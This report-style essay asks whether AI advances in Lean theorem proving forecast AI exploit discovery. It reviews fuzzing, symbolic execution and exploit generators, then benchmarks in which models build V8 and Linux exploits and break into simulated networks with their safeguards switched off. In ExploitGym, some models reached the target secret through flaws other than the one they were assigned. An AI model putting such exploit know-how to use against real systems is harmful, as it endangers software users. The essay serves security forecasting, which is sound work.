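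The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on November 20 is longer still, at about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and its mathematics is new. Nobody had to read all of it to check it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several kernels, written by different programmers in different languages, then checked an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. Using more than one kernel guards against a bug in any one of them. Such bugs were a real concern in 2026 because AI models became very good at finding them, as Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche*. One independent kernel accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes,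 according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same theorems and that all six kernels he ran accepted it. The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

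### Where the search stalls

Translating a finished proof into Lean used to be a serious obstacle in itself. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of forty hours per textbook page and, allowing for denser writing, estimates that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would take 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours, though the comparison exaggerates the saving because it sets human labour against elapsed time on an unstated number of machines. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formalize their own papers.

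It is now often harder to check that a theorem is stated correctly than to check its proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard counts about 290 results among them that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Checking is harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Search can expose some incorrect statements, and h1 found several by disproving them.

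Missing definitions also slow the search, because a model has to build the concepts before it can use them. Machine-written code doesn't always provide definitions that the next project can use. Avigad and colleagues describe an AI-generated formalization of sphere packing results, which the original human team found easier to discard than to clean up.

Long proofs are difficult even when every step is manageable. The longest proof that h1 completed was 7,124 lines, and its longest successful attempt took 95 hours. Larger projects have to be split among agents that share results, which can go badly, as the early failures on Fermat's Last Theorem show. Moalla and colleagues note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes result, and that these agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

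Problems that call for a new idea remain the hardest. The proof about primes depended on thinking of n! + 1, which careful checking could not have supplied. The Riemann proof shows that mathematicians working with AI can now find new ideas for even the most famous problems, but such successes are too few to show how often these searches fail. The h1 experiment gives some indication, since it settled eight of 236 open targets (3.4%), compared with 78% of the problems that mathematicians had already solved.

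Progress on long, intricate proofs may matter more for forecasting exploit discovery than progress on new ideas. Many vulnerabilities are well-known types of mistakes in unfamiliar code. Finding one may require a lot of careful reasoning about how the parts of a program interact, but no new concepts.

### Proofs about software

Proofs about software take this kind of patience. Many of the theorems are claims in Hoare logic about the states in which a program can end. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified programs, emphasises that the prover must reason about executable code, explicit specifications and subtle side conditions. Such proofs can be far longer than the programs themselves. He et al. estimate that verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof, for about 10,000 lines of C.

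One seL4 theorem concerns capabilities, the kernel's records of who may use what. It states that if the kernel contains no dangling pointers, which are references to things that no longer exist, then swapping two capabilities does not create any. The human proof takes three steps. In a test by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove the theorem. They misused a tactic specific to the project and cited lemmas that do not exist. The tactic search described earlier, with a much smaller model trained on seL4's own proofs, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in the team's seL4 test.

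Those general models are now old, and newer ones need less help. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole lemmas about software to Claude Code with Opus 4.7, without specialising it for proofs. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent for Rocq that proved over 90% of the theorems it attempted in a code repository published after the agent's language model came out. The paper argues that just connecting a general coding agent to Rocq is not enough, and reports that its agent costs much less than Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. This fits the h1 results, in which a general model did well only with a good interface to the checker.

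General models have also produced verified software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a model with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the new code correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes how Claude later wrote a new kernel for Lean, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy human supervision.

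This work is closer to security than olympiad problems are. Dangling pointers are a common source of exploitable flaws, and proving that a program has none requires considering every way one could arise. The search method also has something in common with bug-hunting, because He and colleagues' program looks for counterexamples to its intermediate claims. Unlike algebra proofs, software proofs concern the properties that attackers try to break, so gains on them should count for more in a forecast than equal gains on PutnamBench or FATE-X.

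The seL4 test contains only theorems that people have already proved, so a failed attempt always reflects a weakness in the prover rather than a flaw in the software. When an attempt fails on new code, the auditor doesn't know which of these is the cause.

Software proofs also tend to leave out the parts of a machine that exploits depend on. The zlib proof covers the new Lean code, not the C version that most computers run. The consistency proof for con-leche does not rule out bugs in the compiler that builds it. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding who may access what, and then test whether the production code behaves the same way. Dullien's weird states occur in the real machine, after the software has stopped behaving like its model. Better software proving should therefore help more with noticing that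 a safety argument fails, which is part of vulnerability discovery, than with working out what an attacker can do next.

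## How fuzzing and symbolic execution find flaws

Symbolic execution depends on a theorem prover, while its main rival, fuzzing, involves no proving. Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s, long before language models could prove theorems or find bugs, so its history is an early test of whether better proving leads to better exploit discovery.

### Mutating inputs and keeping what reaches new code

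The simplest fuzzers use no information about the program they test. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), an article by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a short script that ran 1,168 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, with each single-letter option and a very long file name. In 13 minutes, the script caused 756 crashes, which the team traced to 52 distinct bugs.

Coverage-guided fuzzing improves on this by measuring which parts of the program each input reaches. An engineer supplies a few valid inputs, called seeds, such as small pictures for an image viewer. The fuzzer mutates a seed, perhaps by flipping a bit or splicing in part of another file, and runs the program on the result. Extra instructions inserted into the program record which branches it takes. If the input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds for later mutation.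 Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

A fuzzer can need far fewer guesses if it keeps inputs that are partly correct. Suppose an image format starts with four fixed bytes. If the program checks them one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the input that got there. Each byte takes about 256 guesses, so all four take about 1,000, provided the fuzzer mutates the right byte each time. If the program compares all four at once, an input with three correct bytes reaches no new branch, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it and needs about 4.3 billion guesses. ByteDance's team faced the same difficulty with Lean, which accepts or rejects a proof as a whole, and trained Seed-Prover to prove lemmas separately.

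The fuzzer also checks for crashes. Many memory errors have no visible effect at first, so engineers usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it makes an error such as writing outside a buffer. Sanitizers are the most widely deployed bug oracles, according to Shakevsky and colleagues.

### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution works out its inputs one branch at a time. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025), a survey of the method, gives the example of a function that doubles its input x and does something interesting only if the result is 12. The engine runs the function with x left unknown. At the branch, it records the condition an input must meet to reach the interesting code. This is called the path condition, and here it is 2x = 12. The engine passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver,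 a program that works out whether a formula about numbers, bits or arrays can be made true. The solver returns x = 6, which gives the engine an input that reaches the interesting code.

If the next branch tests whether x is less than 5, the path condition for the true side becomes "2x = 12 and x < 5". No number satisfies this, so the engine drops that side and follows the other. When both sides are possible, the engine copies its state and explores each. KLEE, a widely used engine that Cadar, Dunbar and Engler introduced in *KLEE* (2008), also checks every risky operation, such as a division or a memory access, for inputs on the current path that would make it fail. If there is one, the solver supplies it, and an engineer can confirm the bug by running the original program on it.

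An SMT solver is a theorem prover for a restricted language, since a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no input can follow the path. Leonardo de Moura co-wrote Z3, a leading solver, before he created Lean. The reasoning used in symbolic execution also overlaps with theorem proving. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) shows how to write a step of symbolic execution as a claim in Hoare logic.

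### When guessing is cheap and when solving is

Suppose a program runs the faulty length check described earlier only if its input starts with one exact 32-bit value. The check overflows the buffer for 23.9% of random lengths. A random input has one chance in 2³² of starting with the right value, so random testing would need 2³² ÷ 0.239, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁰, attempts on average, which takes 21 days at 10,000 runs a second. A coverage-guided fuzzer would keep the first input with the right value and then need only a few more tries, but finding that value would still take about five days. A solver finds the value and a suitable pair of lengths at once, because the path condition contains the exact constraints they must satisfy.

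Solvers lose this advantage when a program has many paths. A parser that tests 40 bytes independently has 2⁴⁰ paths, about 1.1 trillion. An engine that explored 1,000 paths a second would need 35 years to cover them. Each extra trip round a loop also creates another path, and when the input determines the number of trips, there may be no limit. This growth is called path explosion. Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on standard Unix commands, and for one that just prints an identifying number for the computer, it had as many as 95,982 unfinished paths at once.

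Some calculations are also easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. A fuzzer only has to run them, whereas a solver has to work back from the required result to an input. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *QSYM*, give the example of a Unix command that identifies file types. If the engine enters the code that decompresses data, it gets stuck on the resulting equations and never reaches the rest of the program. Cryptographic hashes are harder still, since their designers meant them to be irreversible. (A fuzzer cannot find an input with a prescribed hash either.)

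System calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, cause a different problem. The code that handles them lies outside the program, so the engine needs its own model of what the operating system does. Yun and colleagues found that angr, another popular engine, modelled only 22 of the 337 system calls in one version of Linux, and that some of those models were wrong. For instance, when a program requested the contents of a file, angr could return empty memory.

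### From KLEE to the Cyber Grand Challenge

King, one of the inventors of symbolic execution, wrote that the theorem provers of the 1970s made the technique impossible even for modest programming languages, as Bailey and Nicholas recount. SMT solvers removed that obstacle. By 2008 Cadar and colleagues could run KLEE on 452 programs totaling more than 430,000 lines of code, and it found 56 serious bugs. Three of these had gone unnoticed for over 15 years in Coreutils, the basic commands that come with most Linux systems. At Microsoft, a solver-based tool called SAGE found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered in Windows 7, and other methods had missed all the bugs SAGE found, according to Godefroid's slides *Applications of SMT to Test Generation* (2012). Better proving led to more bug discoveries in these years.

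Researchers then tried using solvers to write exploits. A path condition describes the inputs that reach a flaw. If the engine adds the requirement that the processor's next instruction come from attacker-supplied data, any solution is an exploit. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) applied this method to 14 open-source projects and generated 16 exploits, two for previously unknown flaws. The Carnegie Mellon team later tried AEG's successor, Mayhem, on the 52 Debian bugs. The team found by hand that five were exploitable in this way, and Mayhem produced exploits for four of them in at most 28 seconds each.

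In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament for machines with no human help. More than 100 American entrants had registered (USENIX, 2018), and seven reached the final, where they competed for nearly $4 million in prizes, as DARPA announced. Mayhem won and became the first machine invited to DEF CON's hacking contest (DARPA, 2016). But the Cyber Grand Challenge avoided one of the method's worst problems, because its programs ran on a special operating system with only seven system calls.

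Another system, Driller, used fuzzing for the easy branches and symbolic execution for the hard ones. On 126 programs from the Challenge, it generated six crashing inputs that neither method found alone. Yun and colleagues argue that such hybrids failed to scale to large real programs mainly because their symbolic execution engines translate and imitate each instruction instead of letting the processor run it. Most researchers had blamed path explosion and slow solvers. Yun and colleagues timed the engines KLEE and angr on simple programs with no other paths to explore and no conditions to solve. KLEE still took about 3,000 times as long as the programs themselves, and angr took more than 321,000 times as long.

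QSYM, a hybrid of fuzzing and symbolic execution, symbolically executes only the instructions that depend on the program's input. It is also deliberately less rigorous. When a full path condition has no solution, QSYM solves part of it, and the fuzzer tests whether the resulting input is useful. On a single workstation, QSYM found 13 new vulnerabilities in eight programs, including the video tool ffmpeg. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had missed them despite using hundreds of servers. An exploit that works still counts even if the reasoning behind it was faulty, whereas one unjustified step invalidates a Lean proof. This limits how much a gain in rigour should help exploit discovery.

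### Did better solvers bring more exploits?

The Carnegie Mellon article predicts that as people get better at verifying software, they will probably also get better at generating exploits automatically. This is an early version of the forecast that this report examines for AI, and later events only partly support it.

The team's results suggest that solver speed was no longer the main obstacle. In an experiment with 5.6 million queries, 99.98% of the queries the solver could solve took a second or less. Mayhem's difficulty was reaching the part of the program that contained the bug, so it could not handle large programs with bugs deep in the code, such as web browsers. It also took the team almost a year to remove the errors from its model of one small family of processor instructions. A better solver would still have helped sometimes. Mayhem missed the fifth Debian exploit because a single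 condition was too hard for Z3. The condition was unnecessary, and without it Mayhem generated the exploit in less than five seconds.

Path explosion also means that a faster solver helps very little. If the number of paths doubles with each branch, a solver 1,000 times faster lets the engine cover about ten more branches in the same time, even if solving takes up all of that time.

Sean Heelan, who recently tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on QuickJS, built one of the early solver-based exploit generators in 2009 and later became a critic of the approach. In *SMT solvers for software security*, Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles (2012) argue that solvers perform very well, but only after someone has defined the problem for them. Heelan gives the example of memory layout. If the formula omits how an attacker's input affects where the program puts its data, a better solver cannot supply that information.

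Heelan's post *PhD Thesis* identifies a deeper problem in every exploit generator he knew of, including those in the Cyber Grand Challenge. They all tried to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. But exploit writers often discard most of that input and write a program with several stages, in which the bug is one component. This fits the idea that exploitation means programming a weird machine. Heelan divided the work into stages and searched for a solution to each using methods closer to fuzzing than to proving. He tested the system on ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters, which earlier exploit generators had not attempted.

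Symbolic execution seems to have become practical once provers were good enough. After that, gains came increasingly from faster emulation, better models and a better division of the task. This is an inference from a handful of systems. A direct test would run one engine with solvers from different years and count the exploits.

Most of the obstacles that remained have no close counterpart in proof search. Lean users don't have to model an operating system, and Lean's kernel rejects every invalid proof, whereas a sanitizer misses many kinds of flaw. Proof search does have a combinatorial explosion of possible next steps, but a prover can often handle all iterations of a loop at once by finding an invariant, while symbolic engines usually follow them one by one.

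Progress in theorem proving may therefore predict progress in exploit discovery better today than the record of SMT solvers suggests. The general models that now prove theorems in Lean can also read a manual and write a test program, which Z3 could not do even as it got faster at deciding formulas.

### Language models at the bottlenecks

Writing fuzz targets is one of the slowest parts of fuzzing. A software library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so a fuzzer cannot run it directly. Somebody has to write a small program, the fuzz target, that passes generated inputs to the functions in a sensible order. (Engineers often call this a harness, but it is unrelated to the harness around a language model.) Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses language models to write fuzz targets, and open-source projects have adopted some of them, as *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) notes.

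A newer system, SynapseFlow, divides the writing into four stages and returns to an earlier one when something goes wrong. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026) compares it with three other tools on 25 open-source projects.

| Compared with | Branches reached by SynapseFlow | Its bug detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 3.07 times as many | 1.77 times as high |
| CKGFuzzer | 1.71 times as many | 1.51 times as high |
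| PromeFuzz | 4.26 times as many | 1.36 times as high |

SynapseFlow also found seven previously unreported bugs. But the largest gain in coverage came with the smallest gain in bugs found, so a forecaster should not treat coverage and bug counts as interchangeable.

A bad fuzz target also causes false alarms. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes a test of machine-written fuzz targets, each run for an hour. Between 5% and 10% crashed, and a manual check traced the crashes to the targets, which had broken rules that the library's code relied on. This resembles misformalization, because the fuzzer correctly reports a failure in a test that does not represent proper use of the library.

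Language models can also strengthen the oracle. MetaFOE uses a model to infer how the results of related operations should compare and to write fuzz targets that check this. For instance, compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original. In three-hour runs on ten projects, these targets triggered 30 to 508 distinct crashes per project, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). The original fuzz targets had found no crashes on eight of the projects. The crash counts probably overstate the number of real flaws, since a mistaken rule about how results should compare would also make correct software fail.

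In symbolic execution, the most obvious use for a language model is choosing paths. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes KLEECopilot, in which a model reads the source code and marks lines that look dangerous. KLEE then prioritises paths that lead towards the marked lines, and leaves loops that contain none. The researchers ran each method for ten hours per program and repeated every run five times. KLEECopilot covered 125.82% more lines than EMPC, the most recent rival method. However, it found only 87 distinct violations of the sanitizers' rules, compared with 81 for a built-in KLEE strategy that picks paths at random.

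The small lead over random choice suggests that the model was not very good at marking where the flaws were. In the assembler NASM, for example, the model left a recursive section of code unmarked, and KLEECopilot missed violations that a simple depth-first search found. Larger models helped only marginally, but that comparison used old coding models with no more than 33 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Still, it suggests that an older tool that uses a model for only one small job may not find more vulnerabilities every time the model improves.

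Language models have helped more with problems that a solver cannot express. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a Java library that an attacker can reach only by first building a complicated object. One part of the object can come from any of 13 classes and another from any of 12, and most choices fail. No existing SMT solver can handle a condition such as "a class with these properties", but a language model can imitate how programmers build such objects because it has been trained on their code. The paper's system, VulnSage, writes the conditions in ordinary language, has a model write the exploit, runs it and uses the errors to revise it. It succeeded on 53.47% of the flaws in a JavaScript benchmark, about a third more than earlier tools, and also confirmed 146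 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

VulnSage's advantage comes mainly from familiarity with ordinary code, which a model can gain without proving theorems. Skill at proving should matter more for the system in *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a bounded model checker, a tool that looks for errors in all runs of a program up to a fixed length. Language models infer what each piece of code is supposed to do and plan the queries, which the checker resolves. Dividing a large program into claims small enough to check is much like dividing a theorem into lemmas, so a model that has become better at one might well be better at the other.

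## How language-model agents find and exploit vulnerabilities

In systems such as KLEECopilot, people design the procedure and a language model fills in particular steps. An agent instead gets a copy of the software, a goal and ordinary programming tools, and its model decides what to read, what to run and when to stop.

An agent typically reads some code, identifies a possible bug, runs the program to test for it, and confirms the result with an oracle. Given the faulty length check described earlier, it might infer that large lengths could make the 8-bit sum wrap around, test lengths of 200 and 60, and get a sanitizer report of a write outside the buffer. If the test doesn't reveal a bug, the agent revises its hypothesis or moves on to other code.

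*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, describes a longer run. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a five-line program that exposed a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The program made a debugging version of V8 stop at an internal check, but the ordinary version only reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 read the source code and tried a different kind of object, which it guessed would do real damage. V8 then read memory that did not belong to the object. The model confirmed this by varying the input and checking the bytes returned. After many more steps, it had an exploit that ran a program of its choosing. The run took 71 minutes and cost $15.80. The researchers had switched off several of V8's usual defences, and GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded once these were restored.

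Like fuzzers, agents run the program many times and rely on sanitizers. In a few ExploitGym runs, a model that had given up on its assigned flaw used fuzzing to look for another. Unlike fuzzers, agents choose each test for a reason. A fuzzer discards an input that reaches no new code, but an agent can read the error message and work out why the input failed, much as the model in h1 uses Lean's errors. An agent can also infer from comments and documentation what a program should forbid, which an ordinary crash detector cannot do.

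### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a second contest for autonomous systems after its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source C and Java projects totaling 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per completed task.

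At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the technology improved, because only the best seven of the 42 semifinal teams went on. The 54 flaws are also a combined total, so they are an upper limit on what any one system found.

Language models did only part of the finalists' work. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists spent $359,000 in total, with $82,000 going to 1.9 million language-model queries and the rest to other computing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andrew Carney, the programme's manager, praised the teams for using models "alongside traditional dynamic and static analysis techniques". The results therefore show what models could do in 2025 when combined with fuzzers and program analysers. They are weaker evidence about the models' own reasoning, which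 is what better theorem proving might predict.

### From assistance to autonomy

When contest organisers plant the flaws, they know how many there are and can count the ones the systems missed. Because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, Lbath and colleagues rate systems by how much they do without help and how often their results are right.

The autonomy scale runs from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works on them over long periods. At A3, the agent plans and carries out the task, but a person may still have to set up each target or help the agent when it gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target with no intervention. The correctness scale starts at C0, where most results are wrong. At C1, most are right; at C2, they hold up as often as an expert's; and at C3, they do so even in code that experts and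 fuzzers had examined for years. A system gets no credit for an autonomy level if most of its results are wrong.

In early 2024, language models mostly performed steps that people had specified, such as drafting a fix. Discovery reached A4 around June 2025 with XBOW, an agent that submitted reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws in their software. The companies judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. By October 2025, agents could also patch flaws and check their own patches at A4. Mythos Preview reached C3 for discovery in May 2026, when independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. By October, a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, had produced reports on a production codebase, and 94.5% of those reports proved true.

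These percentages measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. A system that reports ten easy flaws and misses a thousand hard ones can still have perfect precision. The map is good evidence that agents no longer need a person to guide them, but much weaker evidence of how thorough they are.

Public records give a rough check on whether more flaws are being found. Lbath and colleagues counted entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The list gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Among flaws of known age, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. We would expect these increases if agents were finding flaws that people and fuzzers had overlooked. Fewer than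 3% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool, so the agents' share of the increase is unknown.

The speed at which flaws are fixed and exploited has hardly changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. For flaws that attackers soon used, the median time from publication to listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has been two to five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with the extra findings, or that attackers may not yet use agents widely. Attack statistics are therefore a poor measure of what agents can do.

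### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Older benchmarks often counted a crash as success, which left out most of the work of exploitation. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides that work into 16 capabilities and tests models on 41 known flaws in V8. The model receives the patch that fixed each flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw. V8's standard defences stay on, including a sandbox that confines damage to one region of memory.

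The capabilities fall into five tiers: running the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining some control over memory inside the sandbox, reaching memory outside it, and taking control of the program. An automatic grader checks every capability. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader hides a random number there that the exploit must return. The exploit has to work in three rounds with different memory layouts, so a model cannot pass by reusing an address that worked once.

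The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which some of the models reached each stage in the best of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Reached memory outside it | Ran code of its choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
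| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second set of runs, the harness also prompted models that got stuck or stopped early. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws across both sets. Lee and Brumley found only one other success, by GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding harness.

The harness mattered much less here than in some of the theorem-proving comparisons. With the extra prompts, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, and neither model reached a more advanced stage of exploitation. The difference between Mythos Preview and the others came mostly from the models rather than the harness.

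One of Mythos Preview's exploits targets a flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed a more reliable plan with the developer of one of them, but they quickly dismissed it as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Mythos Preview carried out that plan without any public description of the technique. Since two experts had already thought of the plan, the model stood out for its ability to complete a long and delicate construction. A prover needs the same ability to formalize a difficult argument.

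ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. A model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to obtain a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. A second model reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw. Standard defences were off in the main test, and Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful cases with them on.

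| Model | Exploited the assigned flaw | Still succeeded with defences on | Got the secret through another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

A perfect score is impossible because many of the flaws do not allow code execution. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 60–70% of them do, so Mythos Preview's 157 would be roughly a quarter of the achievable maximum.

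The scores also depend on persistence. Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped after judging a flaw unexploitable. Dullien noted that human experts make the same mistake. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. A forecaster who looked only at the Claude Opus scores might have concluded that progress had stalled, shortly before Mythos Preview scored ten times as high as Opus 4.6.

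Newer models have surpassed these results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen solutions during training, the company built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on that test and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

Memorised solutions could explain some of the drop from 100% to 39.0%, but so could the choice of flaws. Experts knew or strongly suspected that the original 41 allowed code execution, and this may not be true of all 20 new ones. GPT-6 Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test, so memory cannot account for everything it did. In separate assessments by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox.

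### Finding the flaw in the first place

Progress in discovery is harder to measure. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June 2026, it knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. It relied partly on reports from companies that had used Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks said leading models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, but said it had found no new class of flaw.

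These reports show that the model was useful, but not that it was much better than its predecessors. The best evidence against a large improvement in finding flaws is that the model found only one minor flaw in curl. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier AI tools had. But curl is an unusually hard test, because several earlier searches may have left few flaws for even an excellent model to find.

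Epoch AI also cites a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This suggests that recognising these flaws does not require a very strong model. The claim would be more persuasive if the small models had searched whole projects, because recognising a flaw in a few preselected lines is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

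The extra spending that came with Mythos Preview is still the most serious rival explanation for the surge in findings. A direct test would be to give an older model the same code and budget and count the confirmed flaws. Until someone does this, the surge is better evidence that AI-assisted searching has become worthwhile than that one model is much more capable than earlier ones.

ExploitGym offers some incidental evidence that models may rank differently at finding flaws than at exploiting them. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret without using the assigned flaw 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times, although Mythos Preview was better at exploiting the assigned flaws. In these cases, the model had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. The comparison is rough because the models may have memorized published flaws in these old versions of the software.

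Other evidence from curl suggests a more gradual improvement. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports that curl received were valid. Lbath and colleagues write that by October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports, mostly of low or medium severity. If discovery has improved steadily across many tools while exploit development jumped in a single model, the two will track progress in theorem proving differently and need separate forecasts.

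### Breaking into a simulated network

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills in an attack on a whole network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the office systems, not the industrial ones. AISI reports that a later version completed both ranges.

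AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. EconoTimes's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

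The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them a head start. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the task was still difficult. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

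Zero Energy is more informative about exploit discovery than a range with a planted route, because the models had to find ways in that its designers had not intended. But a complete break-in still requires more than finding exploits.

### Where agents get stuck, and whether provers do too

Large programs contain millions of lines, and a serious flaw may occupy only two or three. An experienced auditor could probably recognise many published flaws if shown the right lines, so much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. ExploitBench removes that difficulty by supplying the patch, and every model in the main test then ran the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Provers have a similar problem when they choose which lemma or construction to try, such as n! + 1, but they know what they are trying to prove, while a bug-hunter may be searching for a flaw that does not exist.

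Exploiting a flaw can require reproducing an unusual state, which provers largely avoid having to do. The flaw may appear only when two operations overlap, or when memory has a particular layout. Someone writing a proof can choose how the operations interleave, as Claude did in *Mizzle*, but an attacker has to make the real machine produce that interleaving. Wang and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons operating-system kernels are so hard to exploit. Many programs use the kernel's memory at once, which makes its layout unpredictable. After a crash, the attacker learns very little about what went wrong, unlike a Lean user after a failed step. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited more than one of the 193 Linux kernel flaws, with 12 and 22 successes respectively.

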